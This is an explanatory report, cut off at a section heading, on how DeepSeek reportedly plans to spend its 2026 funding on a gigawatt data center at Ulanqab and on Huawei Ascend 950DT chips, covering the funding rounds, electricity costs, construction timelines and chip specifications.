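# DeepSeek's plans to spend its 2026 funding on gigawatt data centers and its own inference chips

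## The money DeepSeek raised in 2026 and what it is reported to be for

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade. DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money for its first three years. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that competed with the best American systems and appeared to cost a small fraction as much. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day.

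In 2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time, raising about 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) in two rounds that closed in June and October. The company has never published a plan for spending it. According to press reports, almost all of which rely on unnamed sources, most of the money is meant for computing: a gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia, large purchases of AI chips, and DeepSeek's own chip for running its models.

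These are large sums for a company known for thrift. Much of that reputation comes from a figure of about $6 million for training its model, which circulated widely after R1 appeared. In February 2025, the American investor Elad Gil argued that the market had misread this figure. According to *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), Gil pointed out that it mainly covered the computing for one stage of training, not the data work and experiments that came before. A company can therefore have large computing bills even if its training runs are cheap, as was the case for DeepSeek by 2026.

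### What the money would buy

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. In training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce its prediction errors. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and post-training refines the result. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Unlike a training run, it continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and its cost grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

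Training and inference both run on AI chips, also known as accelerators, which are processors built for the large matrix calculations that AI models need. Training is more demanding because thousands of chips have to work on one job for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a faulty chip, a slow connection or immature software can delay the whole job. Inference consists of separate requests, each of which a much smaller group of chips can handle. This difference matters for a Chinese company that cannot freely buy Nvidia's best products. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had done well at inference but were still struggling with training. *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为芯片 推动国产AI算力部署* (中华网, 2026), an item on the portal China.com, said in September that Chinese chips first came into large-scale use in inference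 because it makes lower demands on a chip's performance and software.

Memory can limit an AI chip as much as its calculation speed does. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch a great many parameters from memory. If the data arrive slowly, the processor waits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory chips beside the processor. A shortage of HBM in 2026 raised the price of finished AI chips and limited how many of them manufacturers could deliver.

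Developers describe the size of the largest data centers by the electricity they can draw, because power limits the number of chips a site can run. A gigawatt is one billion watts. A site drawing that much continuously would use 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year, and 中华网 compares the load to that of about 750,000 households. A gigawatt figure can refer to the power for the whole site or only to the IT power, which is the electricity used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other losses. If cooling and losses take a fifth of a site's electricity, a data center with one gigawatt in total has 800 megawatts for its computers, while one with a gigawatt of IT power needs a supply of 1.25 gigawatts. The number of chips, and therefore the cost, depends on which measure is used, and reports on Chinese projects often leave that unclear.

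### Why Liang began to take outside money

High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had funded it generously. DoNews' *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (2026), a column published two days after the first round closed, put the fund's assets at more than 70 billion yuan and its 2025 return at 56.55 percent. DeepSeek's researchers did not have to justify a quarter without commercial progress. In 2024 Liang told an interviewer that the company had no plans to raise funds in the near term. He said the problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips, meaning the American export controls that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies.

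Two years later Liang was raising more money than any Chinese AI company had before. The fullest account of why is 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), published on the day the second round closed, which begins with staff departures. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model, released at the end of April 2026, lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten of them with an asterisk as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of the first DeepSeek language model, went to the internet company Tencent. Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, left in March, and reports in April said he was at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Larger companies were reportedly offering high pay. DeepSeek could offer stock options, but without outside investors its shares had no market price, so employees could not be told what the options were worth. 虎嗅网 cites the broadcaster CNBC for the claim that these losses were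 the deciding reason to raise money, and reports that Liang told investors a stable team was the one interest he could not compromise on.

If that is right, DeepSeek raised the first round partly because it needed a price for its shares, which had little to do with spending. The company set aside a new pool of options equal to 5 percent of its shares, worth about 17.5 billion yuan on paper at the price the investors paid. Setting aside these options does not use up any of the cash.

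The other reason was computing, and for this DeepSeek did need the cash. It had begun to build and run its own machine rooms, and 虎嗅网 doubts that High-Flyer could have paid for them alone for long. A rough calculation supports this. Most of the 70 billion yuan belongs to clients, as in any hedge fund, and Liang can pass on only what the firm earns from it. If High-Flyer keeps a fifth of its clients' gains, a common arrangement in the industry, a year as good as 2025 would bring in about 5 to 8 billion yuan. Few hedge funds can count on several such years in a row, and even one would not have covered DeepSeek's recent spending. *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, an October article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), puts its spending on AI infrastructure at 11 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

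Demand for computing also comes from both research and serving users. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, a November essay on the same site, describes how a successful developer has to pay for both at once. Research on the next model has no certain result, while users of the current one expect it to be available at all hours. Better engineering lowers the cost of each task, but new services and more users tend to use up the savings, and total spending can keep rising.

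虎嗅网's *千亿All in，AI回报却为零* (2026), a sceptical commentary from late October, argues that DeepSeek's problem can no longer be described as a lack of chips and not of money. DeepSeek cannot buy the most advanced chips, so the commentary expects it to get round the ban by spending its capital on a supply of Chinese ones. By Liang's own estimate, as 虎嗅网 relays it, four Huawei cards do the work of one from Nvidia. Using weaker chips therefore takes more of them, as well as more buildings, cables and electricity, so the embargo raises DeepSeek's costs.

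How fast DeepSeek can spend the money still depends on the supply of chips. 虎嗅网 reported in October that DeepSeek found it easy to raise funds but hard to buy accelerator cards, and 钛媒体 likewise suggested that a lack of money may not be the company's most likely next problem. On this reading, Liang's 2024 remark has held up fairly well, although DeepSeek now needs money, which it did not before.

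### The two rounds

Investors signed the agreements for the first round at the end of May 2026, and the deal closed on June 16. It raised about 51 billion yuan. According to amounts collected by 虎嗅网, Liang, the founder, contributed about 20 billion, or some two fifths of the total, and outside investors supplied about 31 billion. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the group around CATL, the battery manufacturer, about 5 billion. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the venture firms IDG Capital and Monolith invested roughly 3 billion each. Two smaller funds added about 1.5 billion each, and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund about 1 billion.

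An early DoNews report, citing the American technology publication The Information, named a different state investor, the fund through which Beijing finances the semiconductor industry. Company registration records from July confirm that the investor was the AI fund and list it with 0.28 percent of the shares.

Talks on the second round began in mid-July, a month after the first had closed, with a target of at least 10 billion yuan. At the end of July, DeepSeek told several investors that signing would be delayed. Remarks from a closed investor meeting had leaked online, and Liang reportedly wanted a quieter process. The talks resumed in early August with a target of 50 billion yuan, which later rose to 80 billion and finally to 100 billion. The pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before new investment, stayed at about 500 billion yuan. Bloomberg reported the closing on October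 22.

Reports of the final sum differ. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) gave a figure of $15 billion, or 100 billion yuan, on the day of the closing. Shortly afterwards, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly $16 billion, based on details of the round it had obtained. Chinese outlets then reported 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion. The yuan figures differ by 5.5 billion, slightly more than CATL's whole contribution to the first round, so the exchange rate does not explain the gap. The 105.5 billion yuan figure is probably the better one because it came with a breakdown of the investors. It brings the total for both rounds to about 156.5 billion yuan.

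钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家*, from early November, sets the two rounds side by side, and the table combines its figures with those above.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | June 16, 2026 | October 22, 2026 |
| Amount | about 51 billion yuan | about 100 billion yuan in first reports, 105.5 billion in later ones |
| Valuation before the new money | about 350 billion yuan | about 500 billion yuan |
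| Valuation after it | about 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest contributors | Liang about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion, CATL group about 5 billion | Tencent and CATL group, about 10 billion each |
| State investors' share of the round | about 2 percent | about 27 percent |

The reported valuations do not quite match the amount raised. A company worth 500 billion yuan that takes in 105.5 billion should be worth 605.5 billion afterwards, but the reports give 615.5 billion without explaining the other 10 billion. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reminder that the table's figures come from several leaks and not from published accounts.

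State investors account for roughly 28 billion yuan of the second round, compared with about 1 billion of the first. They include the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Several of the other new investors work in industries that DeepSeek has to buy from. 钛媒体 lists ChangXin Memory Technologies, which makes memory chips, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others. Analysts attribute CATL's larger contribution to the electricity and storage that large computing clusters need. DeepSeek reportedly asked would-be investors to set out in writing what data and business cooperation they could offer. However, owning shares does not commit these companies to supply DeepSeek, and no report describes chips or electricity that came with an investment.

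A few documents support the press accounts. The second round was registered in the week before November 22 with 31 investors. Perfect World, a listed games company, announced on October 22 that two funds it had invested in had closed at 7.52 billion and 3.65 billion yuan. The funds' managers, Monolith and Shixiang, both took part in the round. These filings confirm who invested and through which vehicles, but not the total raised. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026), a July analysis of the first round, also warns that the amounts investors promised may differ from what they paid in.

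### Who decides how to spend it

The terms leave that to Liang. Except for the National AI Industry Investment Fund, the outside investors in the first round own no DeepSeek shares directly. They put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership owns the shares. According to 虎嗅网, which notes that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the terms, these investors have no votes or board seats and must keep their stakes for five years.

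The second round follows the same pattern. Its 31 investors came in through another partnership, and Liang owns 99 percent of the firm that runs it. 虎嗅网 reported from the November registration that Liang still controls 75.31 percent of DeepSeek after both rounds, counting his direct and indirect holdings. The AI fund, however, holds its shares directly and can vote them. The July analysis in 虎嗅网 describes this as a channel for votes on computing matters in particular. That would be a notable exception if accurate, but the fund has only 0.28 percent of the shares and could not outvote Liang. The planned stock market listing may bring more disclosure. Until then, Liang decides how DeepSeek uses the 150 billion yuan, and outsiders have to infer his intentions from leaks and the company's public actions.

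### The reported uses

Some of the best evidence on those intentions is a job advertisement for an engineer to plan data centers, which DeepSeek posted on its own website in early June, shortly before the first round closed. *DeepSeek开招土木老哥*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reproduces the text. DeepSeek offers recruits the chance to work on infrastructure "from MW to GW" (megawatts to gigawatts), and mentions liquid cooling, high-density power supply and systems on which tens of thousands of processors might one day depend. It had been advertising since April for staff to operate a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. In the June advertisement, the company itself stated an ambition to build at gigawatt scale, but it gave no date or budget and did not connect the work with the money it was raising.

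凤凰网科技's *融了500亿，梁文锋开始大搞基建了* (2026), on the technology pages of the broadcaster Phoenix, concluded on June 9 that the new money was going into computing infrastructure and products. It drew both conclusions from job advertisements. The product openings were for a product manager and engineers to work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The inference is sensible, but job openings show what a company wants to do and give little indication of how much it will spend on each part.

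In July, other outlets cited a Financial Times report that the funding was for data centers, chips and AI agents. Details of the Inner Mongolia site followed in September, when TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributed the plan to people familiar with it. When the second round closed in October, 虎嗅网 wrote that DeepSeek had never published a breakdown of its spending but that, based on the available information, computing would take by far the largest share. This is the most direct statement of the claim, but it is the writer's inference from earlier reports and gives no percentages.

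A fuller version, from November 2026, lists gigawatt data centers, bulk purchases of chips and an inference chip together. Its first publisher and its sourcing remain untraced, as does any division of the money among the three, so the claim that most of the funding is for computing rests on the July and October reports. That claim is still likely, because it fits the job advertisements, the chip plans and the 11 billion yuan that DeepSeek reportedly spent on infrastructure between January and July. DeepSeek's other known investments are also tiny by comparison. It bought about 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree when that company went public, and it led a funding round of some tens of millions of dollars for Winverse AI, a robotics start-up. Even if DeepSeek had paid for the whole Winverse round, the two investments would total less than 1 percent of what it raised.

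Cash that DeepSeek does not spend may be the more important exception. According to 钛媒体, which cites foreign media, Liang doubled the second round from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan for two reasons. Nvidia hardware had become more expensive in China, where the price of a server with eight B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, and he wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapses. Liang had a warning in MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese model developers whose shares fell by more than 80 percent from their peaks after they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. No outlet has reported the planned size of the reserve, and the amount left for data centers and chips could be well below 150 billion yuan.

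## The gigawatt data center at Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, has one of China's largest clusters of data centers. In July 2026, unnamed people told Bloomberg that DeepSeek planned to add about one gigawatt of capacity there. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but it began advertising for staff in the city in April.

### From job advertisements to a reported plan

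The April advertisements were for a senior operations engineer and a senior delivery manager, at up to 30,000 yuan a month. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* describes duties from the start of a construction project to the daily operation of the finished site. DeepSeek had previously advertised jobs only in Hangzhou and Beijing.

A company also needs such people when it puts its own servers in someone else's building, and DeepSeek may already have been doing that. An August commentary on 虎嗅网 says the city's big-data bureau listed DeepSeek, along with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, among companies with model-training projects in Ulanqab. It concludes that DeepSeek probably rented machine rooms there before deciding to build. 凤凰网科技 likewise took the advertisements to mean that a large cluster had reached delivery and operation.

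The June advertisement for a design engineer is better evidence of a plan to build. The job covers site selection, layout and construction drawings, and a tenant would need little of that work.

Bloomberg's report followed on July 31. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), which summarizes the report, says DeepSeek intends to build its own facility and lease more capacity from other companies. Two of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek was pushing to have at least part of the data center running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg also found a current DeepSeek advertisement that mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus. DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

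It is unclear whether the gigawatt includes the leased capacity. The August commentary treats it as the total of the leased capacity and DeepSeek's own buildings, in which case those buildings would be smaller than the headlines suggest. The reports also leave unclear whether the figure means IT power or the supply to the whole site.

Over the following months, the press wrote about the project with more certainty. *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), stated as fact on September 1 that DeepSeek had put its June funding into the site. In October, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) wrote that DeepSeek "is building" there, but attributed this to earlier reports. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, however, notes that all reporting on the site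 since July has relied on unnamed sources. The *DeepSeek Ulanqab* entry in the directory Data Center Map lists the site as planned and gives no public location.

Other companies' projects in the city are documented. In April 2026, for example, Alibaba updated the official registration for a 2.45 billion yuan extension to one of its buildings. A similar registration for DeepSeek, a construction tender or a satellite image of an identified site would be much stronger evidence than another anonymous account.

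Ulanqab is the only location named so far. In October, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was spending more on building "more AI data centers", according to DoNews's account in Chinese, but Bloomberg did not name a second location. The plural could refer to leased rooms or to several buildings on one campus, so it is weak evidence for another gigawatt site.

### Owning and renting

DeepSeek could have continued to rent. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) suggests that big Chinese technology companies spend less on infrastructure than American ones partly because they rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own.

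One reason for DeepSeek to own the data center is control over its design. AI servers draw more than ten times the industry average electricity per rack, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). A landlord who wants many tenants has to build for a range of equipment, while an owner can plan the power supply, liquid cooling and network around one type of machine. This is useful to DeepSeek if it fills the site with Huawei chips and later with its own.

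Owning a data center can also lower the cost per unit of computing, because an owner doesn't pay for a landlord's profit and can negotiate its own electricity contracts. 虎嗅's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026), an article from the newspaper IT Times, calculates that every 0.01 yuan off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves a fully loaded gigawatt site almost 90 million yuan a year.

These savings depend on keeping the chips busy. An idle chip costs its owner nearly as much as a working one, so the same amount of computing costs about twice as much on chips that work 30 percent of the time as on chips that work 60 percent. A Tencent Cloud manager said in 2026 that chips in Chinese AI data centers were in use less than 30 percent of the time on average. DeepSeek's demand seems uneven, since the company doubles the price of its V4.1 Flash model at busy hours. It can use some of the quiet hours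 for training and research, which a company that only serves users cannot do.

Commentators also bring up reliability. DeepSeek's chatbot went down on the night of March 29, 2026. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek recovers from unexpected 12-hour crash* (2026) put the outage at nearly 12 hours, the longest in the company's history. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China’s AI Demand Surge* (2026) put it at 10 hours, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026) reported 7 hours and 13 minutes, citing DeepSeek's status page. The accounts probably differ because there were two incidents. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Outage Lasts Over Seven Hours, Raises Reliability Questions*, DeepSeek reported a fault at 9:35 pm and declared it resolved about two hours later, then worked on another until 10:33 the next morning.

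DeepSeek never explained the cause, so this is a weak argument for owning a data center. A new building would not have prevented a software fault. If the company had too few chips, renting more would have helped just as much, and sooner. Moving most of the computing to one campus also adds a risk, since a single power or network failure there could stop much of the service.

The shortage of computing capacity that spring is a better argument. Caixin Global reported that coding packages from Alibaba Cloud and the model developer Zhipu had gone up in price or sold out as demand surged. Alibaba rents out computing capacity and also develops models that compete with DeepSeek's. A company that rents from a competitor cannot be sure of getting more capacity when demand is high.

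The main arguments for renting are speed and flexibility. The landlord has already obtained the land and the power connection, and it bears the loss if demand falls or the next generation of chips needs a different building. Ulanqab may soon have many landlords. In late August 2026, five data center companies signed agreements there for sites with a combined 6.3 gigawatts. If they build even half of that, DeepSeek will be able to bargain over rents. Its reported mix of owning and leasing makes sense because it can own the capacity it expects to use around the clock and lease the rest, including what it needs before its own site is ready.

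### Why Ulanqab

DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou lies in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the energy research firm BNEF ranks the delta as China's most competitive region for data centers. But BNEF expects high electricity costs and limits on energy use to hold back data center growth there. Since 2022, the government has been steering computing to the west under its Eastern Data, Western Compute program. Ma reads the June 2026 national energy plan as a further step, which would use data centers to absorb wind and solar power that western regions cannot otherwise sell.

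Ulanqab's climate reduces the electricity needed for cooling. The average annual temperature is about 4.3 degrees Celsius, and IT Times reports that data centers can use naturally cold air or water for nearly ten months of the year. Less electricity for cooling means a lower power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity a whole site uses divided by what its computing equipment uses. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* gives the government's target for data centers in the region as below 1.2. At exactly 1.2, a site with a total supply of one gigawatt would have about 833 megawatts for its computers. DeepSeek's site has no published figure.

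The city's electricity is cheap, although the prices in circulation measure different things.

| Yuan per kilowatt-hour | What the price refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | average in two long-term purchase contracts of data companies in Inner Mongolia, excluding other charges | 虎嗅 |
| 0.28 | low end of contracts for direct supply from a wind or solar plant | 虎嗅网 |
| about 0.36 | full price at some computing centers in Ulanqab | 虎嗅 |
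| above 0.60 | common full price in eastern China | 虎嗅网 |

A gigawatt site running at full load all year would pay about 3.1 billion yuan for electricity in Ulanqab, at 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and 5.3 billion in the east, at 0.60. Ulanqab would save it roughly 2.2 billion a year. Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* quotes a claim that data centers of the same scale save 5 billion yuan a year, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) applies that saving to a one-gigawatt site. This figure looks too high, because it exceeds the site's whole electricity bill in Ulanqab and would require a price of about 0.92 yuan elsewhere.

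According to the August commentary on 虎嗅网, the boom is due to the electricity grid rather than to cold air and low prices. Ulanqab already had both in 2013, when Huawei became its first data center investor, but for years afterwards the city mainly attracted storage and backup. Two national grid companies serve most of China, but western Inner Mongolia has a separate grid owned by the regional government. This makes it easier to approve direct supply, in which a wind or solar plant feeds a data center through a dedicated line. The data center then avoids transmission charges and surcharges. At a saving of 0.07 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt site with an average load of 80 percent would pay close to 500 million yuan less a year. The grid company loses that income, but its owner, the regional government, wants the investment.

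As evidence, the commentary compares the two halves of the region. Eastern Inner Mongolia is just as cold and windy, and its city of Chifeng is slightly closer to Beijing, but it is on the national grid. Of the 42 AI computing projects that Inner Mongolia added in the first half of 2026, 37 went to three western cities. The comparison is suggestive, but the grid is not the only difference. China Daily describes Ulanqab and Hohhot, the regional capital, as parts of one data center cluster that already had more than 90 percent of Inner Mongolia's computing power in May. New projects may be going there for the existing suppliers, cables and experienced staff rather than for the grid.

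One site in Ulanqab already uses direct supply. The company 中金数据 opened it in July 2025 with 300 megawatts of wind and solar power, 45 megawatts of storage and its own substation. The company expects these local plants to supply about 70 percent of the site's electricity at full operation, or 848 million kilowatt-hours a year. To reach the same share, a fully loaded gigawatt site would need about 2.2 gigawatts of wind and solar plants and over 300 megawatts of storage. The public grid, which still uses coal power, would have to supply the remaining 30 percent. No outlet has reported which supply arrangement DeepSeek intends to use.

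A signal takes about 4.2 milliseconds to travel from Ulanqab to Beijing and back by optical cable. This delay hardly affects training, and chatbot users would not notice it. According to the August commentary, the train is more important, because DeepSeek's researchers in Beijing can reach Ulanqab in about two hours when a newly installed system develops a fault.

The other campuses show that large sites can work in the city, but they also compete for its land and power. Commitments for data centers in Ulanqab rose from 3.3 to about 12.5 gigawatts in the year to June 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited by IT Times. By August, developers had signed contracts for more than 7 million standard racks but had built only 650,000. Some contracted projects were still waiting for land because the city had run short of the quotas it needs to release plots for construction.

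At full load, DeepSeek's gigawatt site would roughly double the electricity use of Ulanqab's internet data services from its level in the first half of 2026. Caixin Global reports that these services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in that period, 85 percent more than a year earlier, which corresponds to an average load of about 0.92 gigawatts. Water may also become a constraint, because many cooling systems work by evaporating it. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026), a November report from Ulanqab, raises the question of how long a drought-prone region can sustain the boom.

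### What CATL could supply

A site like DeepSeek's could use batteries from CATL, one of the company's largest investors, to store wind power for calm hours, keep servers running for the minutes that backup generators need to start, and smooth the site's power demand. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait for data together, so demand can swing sharply within seconds. A grid or a nearby wind farm has difficulty following such swings, but a battery can respond almost at once.

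CATL has been buying into other parts of the data center business. 旧叔 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek 站在了 IPO 门前* that CATL paid about 6.4 billion yuan in May 2026 to become the largest shareholder of VNET, a data center landlord with more than 50 sites. In August, it put another 4.1 billion yuan into the parent of Zhongheng Electric, which makes high-voltage direct-current power systems for data centers. These systems convert the grid's alternating current to direct current once, before distributing it, which avoids some of the losses in conventional designs and makes batteries easier to connect.

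旧叔 infers from these deals that CATL wants to sell DeepSeek a complete power system for Ulanqab. DeepSeek would be a natural customer, and VNET, which already runs a campus in the city, could also lease it space. But 旧叔 names no supply contract or lease between CATL's companies and DeepSeek. Both purchases would make sense without DeepSeek as a customer, because every large data center needs this equipment. CATL may also have bought its DeepSeek shares mainly as a financial investment, and their price had already risen between the two rounds.

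The largest expense at Ulanqab would be chips. The 160,000 Huawei chips reported for the site would cost more than 40 billion yuan at list price, or at least 8 billion a year over five years. Electricity for a full gigawatt would cost about 3 billion a year. The commentary overstates the importance of power, citing a brokerage estimate that electricity accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the operating costs of AI models, which can hardly include the cost of the chips. CATL could lower DeepSeek's costs and help it get a stable power supply, but it cannot remove the expense of the chips.

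### From land to a running site

A developer first needs land, official approval and a promise of power from the grid company. A gigawatt is too much for ordinary local lines, so high-voltage lines must carry the electricity to the site, where substations reduce the voltage in stages. Meanwhile, builders put up the halls and install transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. Once these are in place, technicians move in the servers, connect them and test the whole system under load. Developers usually complete one hall at a time, so the first can operate while others are still under construction.

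Caixin Global reports that a data center usually takes 6 to 12 months to build in China, compared with 12 to 24 in the United States, and that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. In modular construction, factories assemble large parts of the power and cooling systems in advance. These times are useful estimates for a single building on a prepared plot, but a campus takes much longer.

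Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, has used satellite images to reconstruct the history of two comparable campuses. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers VNET's campus in Ulanqab, and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a Huawei site near Hohhot. The group estimates a building's IT power from the number and size of the cooling units on its roof. It looks for signs that the building is operating, such as water vapor over cooling towers or moving fans. If it finds none, it assumes the servers take three months to install after the building is complete. The table counts months from the start of land clearing.

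| | VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei, Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | March 2024 | October 2023 |
| First building in operation | July 2025, 38 megawatts (15 months) | June 2025, 42 megawatts (20 months) |
| IT power in operation, autumn 2026 | 221 megawatts, reached after 20 months | 170 megawatts, reached after 34 months |
| Epoch AI's projection | 700 megawatts around September 2027 (41 months) | 351 megawatts in February 2028 (52 months) |

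At VNET's pace of 15 months, DeepSeek would have had to start clearing land by the end of September 2026 to have a first building running at the end of 2027. Starting by the end of December 2026 would be enough to have it running at the end of March 2028. At Huawei's pace of 20 months, even the later target would have required work to begin in July 2026, when Bloomberg first reported the plan. In June, DeepSeek was still advertising for an engineer to plan such sites, so it probably has to match or beat VNET's pace. Modular construction could help if the land and the power connection are ready.

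The reported target is therefore tight but possible for a first building, which in both of Epoch AI's cases supplied about 40 megawatts, or 4 percent of a gigawatt. By constructing several buildings at once, DeepSeek might reach one or two hundred megawatts in early 2028. The full gigawatt would take much longer. If VNET meets the projection, it will have added an average of about 17 megawatts of IT power a month. At that rate, a site begun at the end of 2026 would take nearly five years, until late 2031, to reach a gigawatt of IT power.

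A better-funded developer could work on more buildings at once, and one company in Ulanqab says it has built at gigawatt scale. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the green technology company Envision opened a campus there in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. That figure is for the finished campus and does not show how much was running on opening day. A week earlier, Bloomberg reported that a one-gigawatt AI data center would be far larger than any that a Chinese company was operating.

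Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in October that Huawei could at first deliver only about 16,000 of the 160,000 chips intended for the site, so the first halls may be ready before there are enough chips to fill them.

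## The order for 160,000 Huawei chips

In early September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at Ulanqab. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the matter and that neither company confirmed the plan. Bloomberg described a plan whose timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make, though headline writers soon called it an order. No signed contract or delivery schedule is publicly known.

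DeepSeek wanted the chips for inference. Outlook Business, summarizing Bloomberg, reports that the company had no current plans to train models on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well. By October, other reports said DeepSeek was preparing to use them for both. The chips would fill only part of the site but still make it one of the largest known Huawei clusters. For comparison, Channel Insider mentions a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster in Shenzhen and a model that the delivery company Meituan trained on 50,000 Chinese chips.

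DeepSeek came closest to confirming the order in a remark about its prices. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a shortage of high-end computing limited the service it could offer on its V4 Pro model. DeepSeek expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, Huawei's large linked systems, arrived in volume. The company is therefore counting on these machines, but it could also use them in Huawei's cloud or in rented space, and DeepSeek did not say how many it expected.

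### What the 950DT can do

A model answers a user in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens in the prompt together, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. The speed then depends mainly on memory, because for each new token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute the earlier text.

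Huawei makes a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage, with the same processor in both. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits prefill. The 950DT has fast high-bandwidth memory and suits decode and training. Its specifications come from Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech in Shanghai that set out Huawei's chip plans for the following three years:

| | Ascend 950DT as announced |
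|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 1 petaflop (a million billion calculations per second) |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second |
| Connection to other chips | 2 terabytes per second, both directions together |
| Availability | fourth quarter of 2026 |

The chip is faster with 4-bit numbers because each one takes half the space of an 8-bit number and needs less circuitry to multiply. 4-bit numbers are also less precise, so a developer has to check that the model's answers do not get worse.

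Bandwidth matters so much for decode because the chip has to read from memory at every step. At 4 terabytes per second, it needs 36 milliseconds to read 144 gigabytes. If every step of an answer required the whole memory, the chip could manage about 28 steps per second, however fast it calculated. DeepSeek's models do better because their mixture-of-experts design uses only a small part of the parameters for each token. But a chip serves many users at once, and it has to read more memory at each step because their tokens use different experts and each user has a separate KV cache. DeepSeek has been working to shrink the cache. When it announced V4.1 Flash in September, it said the model needed a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation because its cache was smaller.

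The chips in Huawei's catalog are weaker than the one in the speech. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists 96 gigabytes of memory for each 950DT, and 58.8 petaflops with 8-bit numbers for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 0.92 per chip. In an eight-chip server, each chip reaches only 0.80 petaflops, according to Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications*. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a researcher's notes on the product line, reports that Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of the cores that do the matrix calculations, and with two sizes of memory. This likely explains the differences, since the three speeds are almost exactly in proportion to the core counts. Chipmakers often switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a lower grade, so Huawei may be getting too few flawless chips to fill its big systems.

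Supply is probably also a reason for the smaller memory. Epoch AI infers that the 96-gigabyte version uses stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve, which is closer to what Chinese manufacturers can already mass-produce. The secondhand account of Bloomberg's report does not specify which version DeepSeek would receive.

### How Huawei links 8,192 chips

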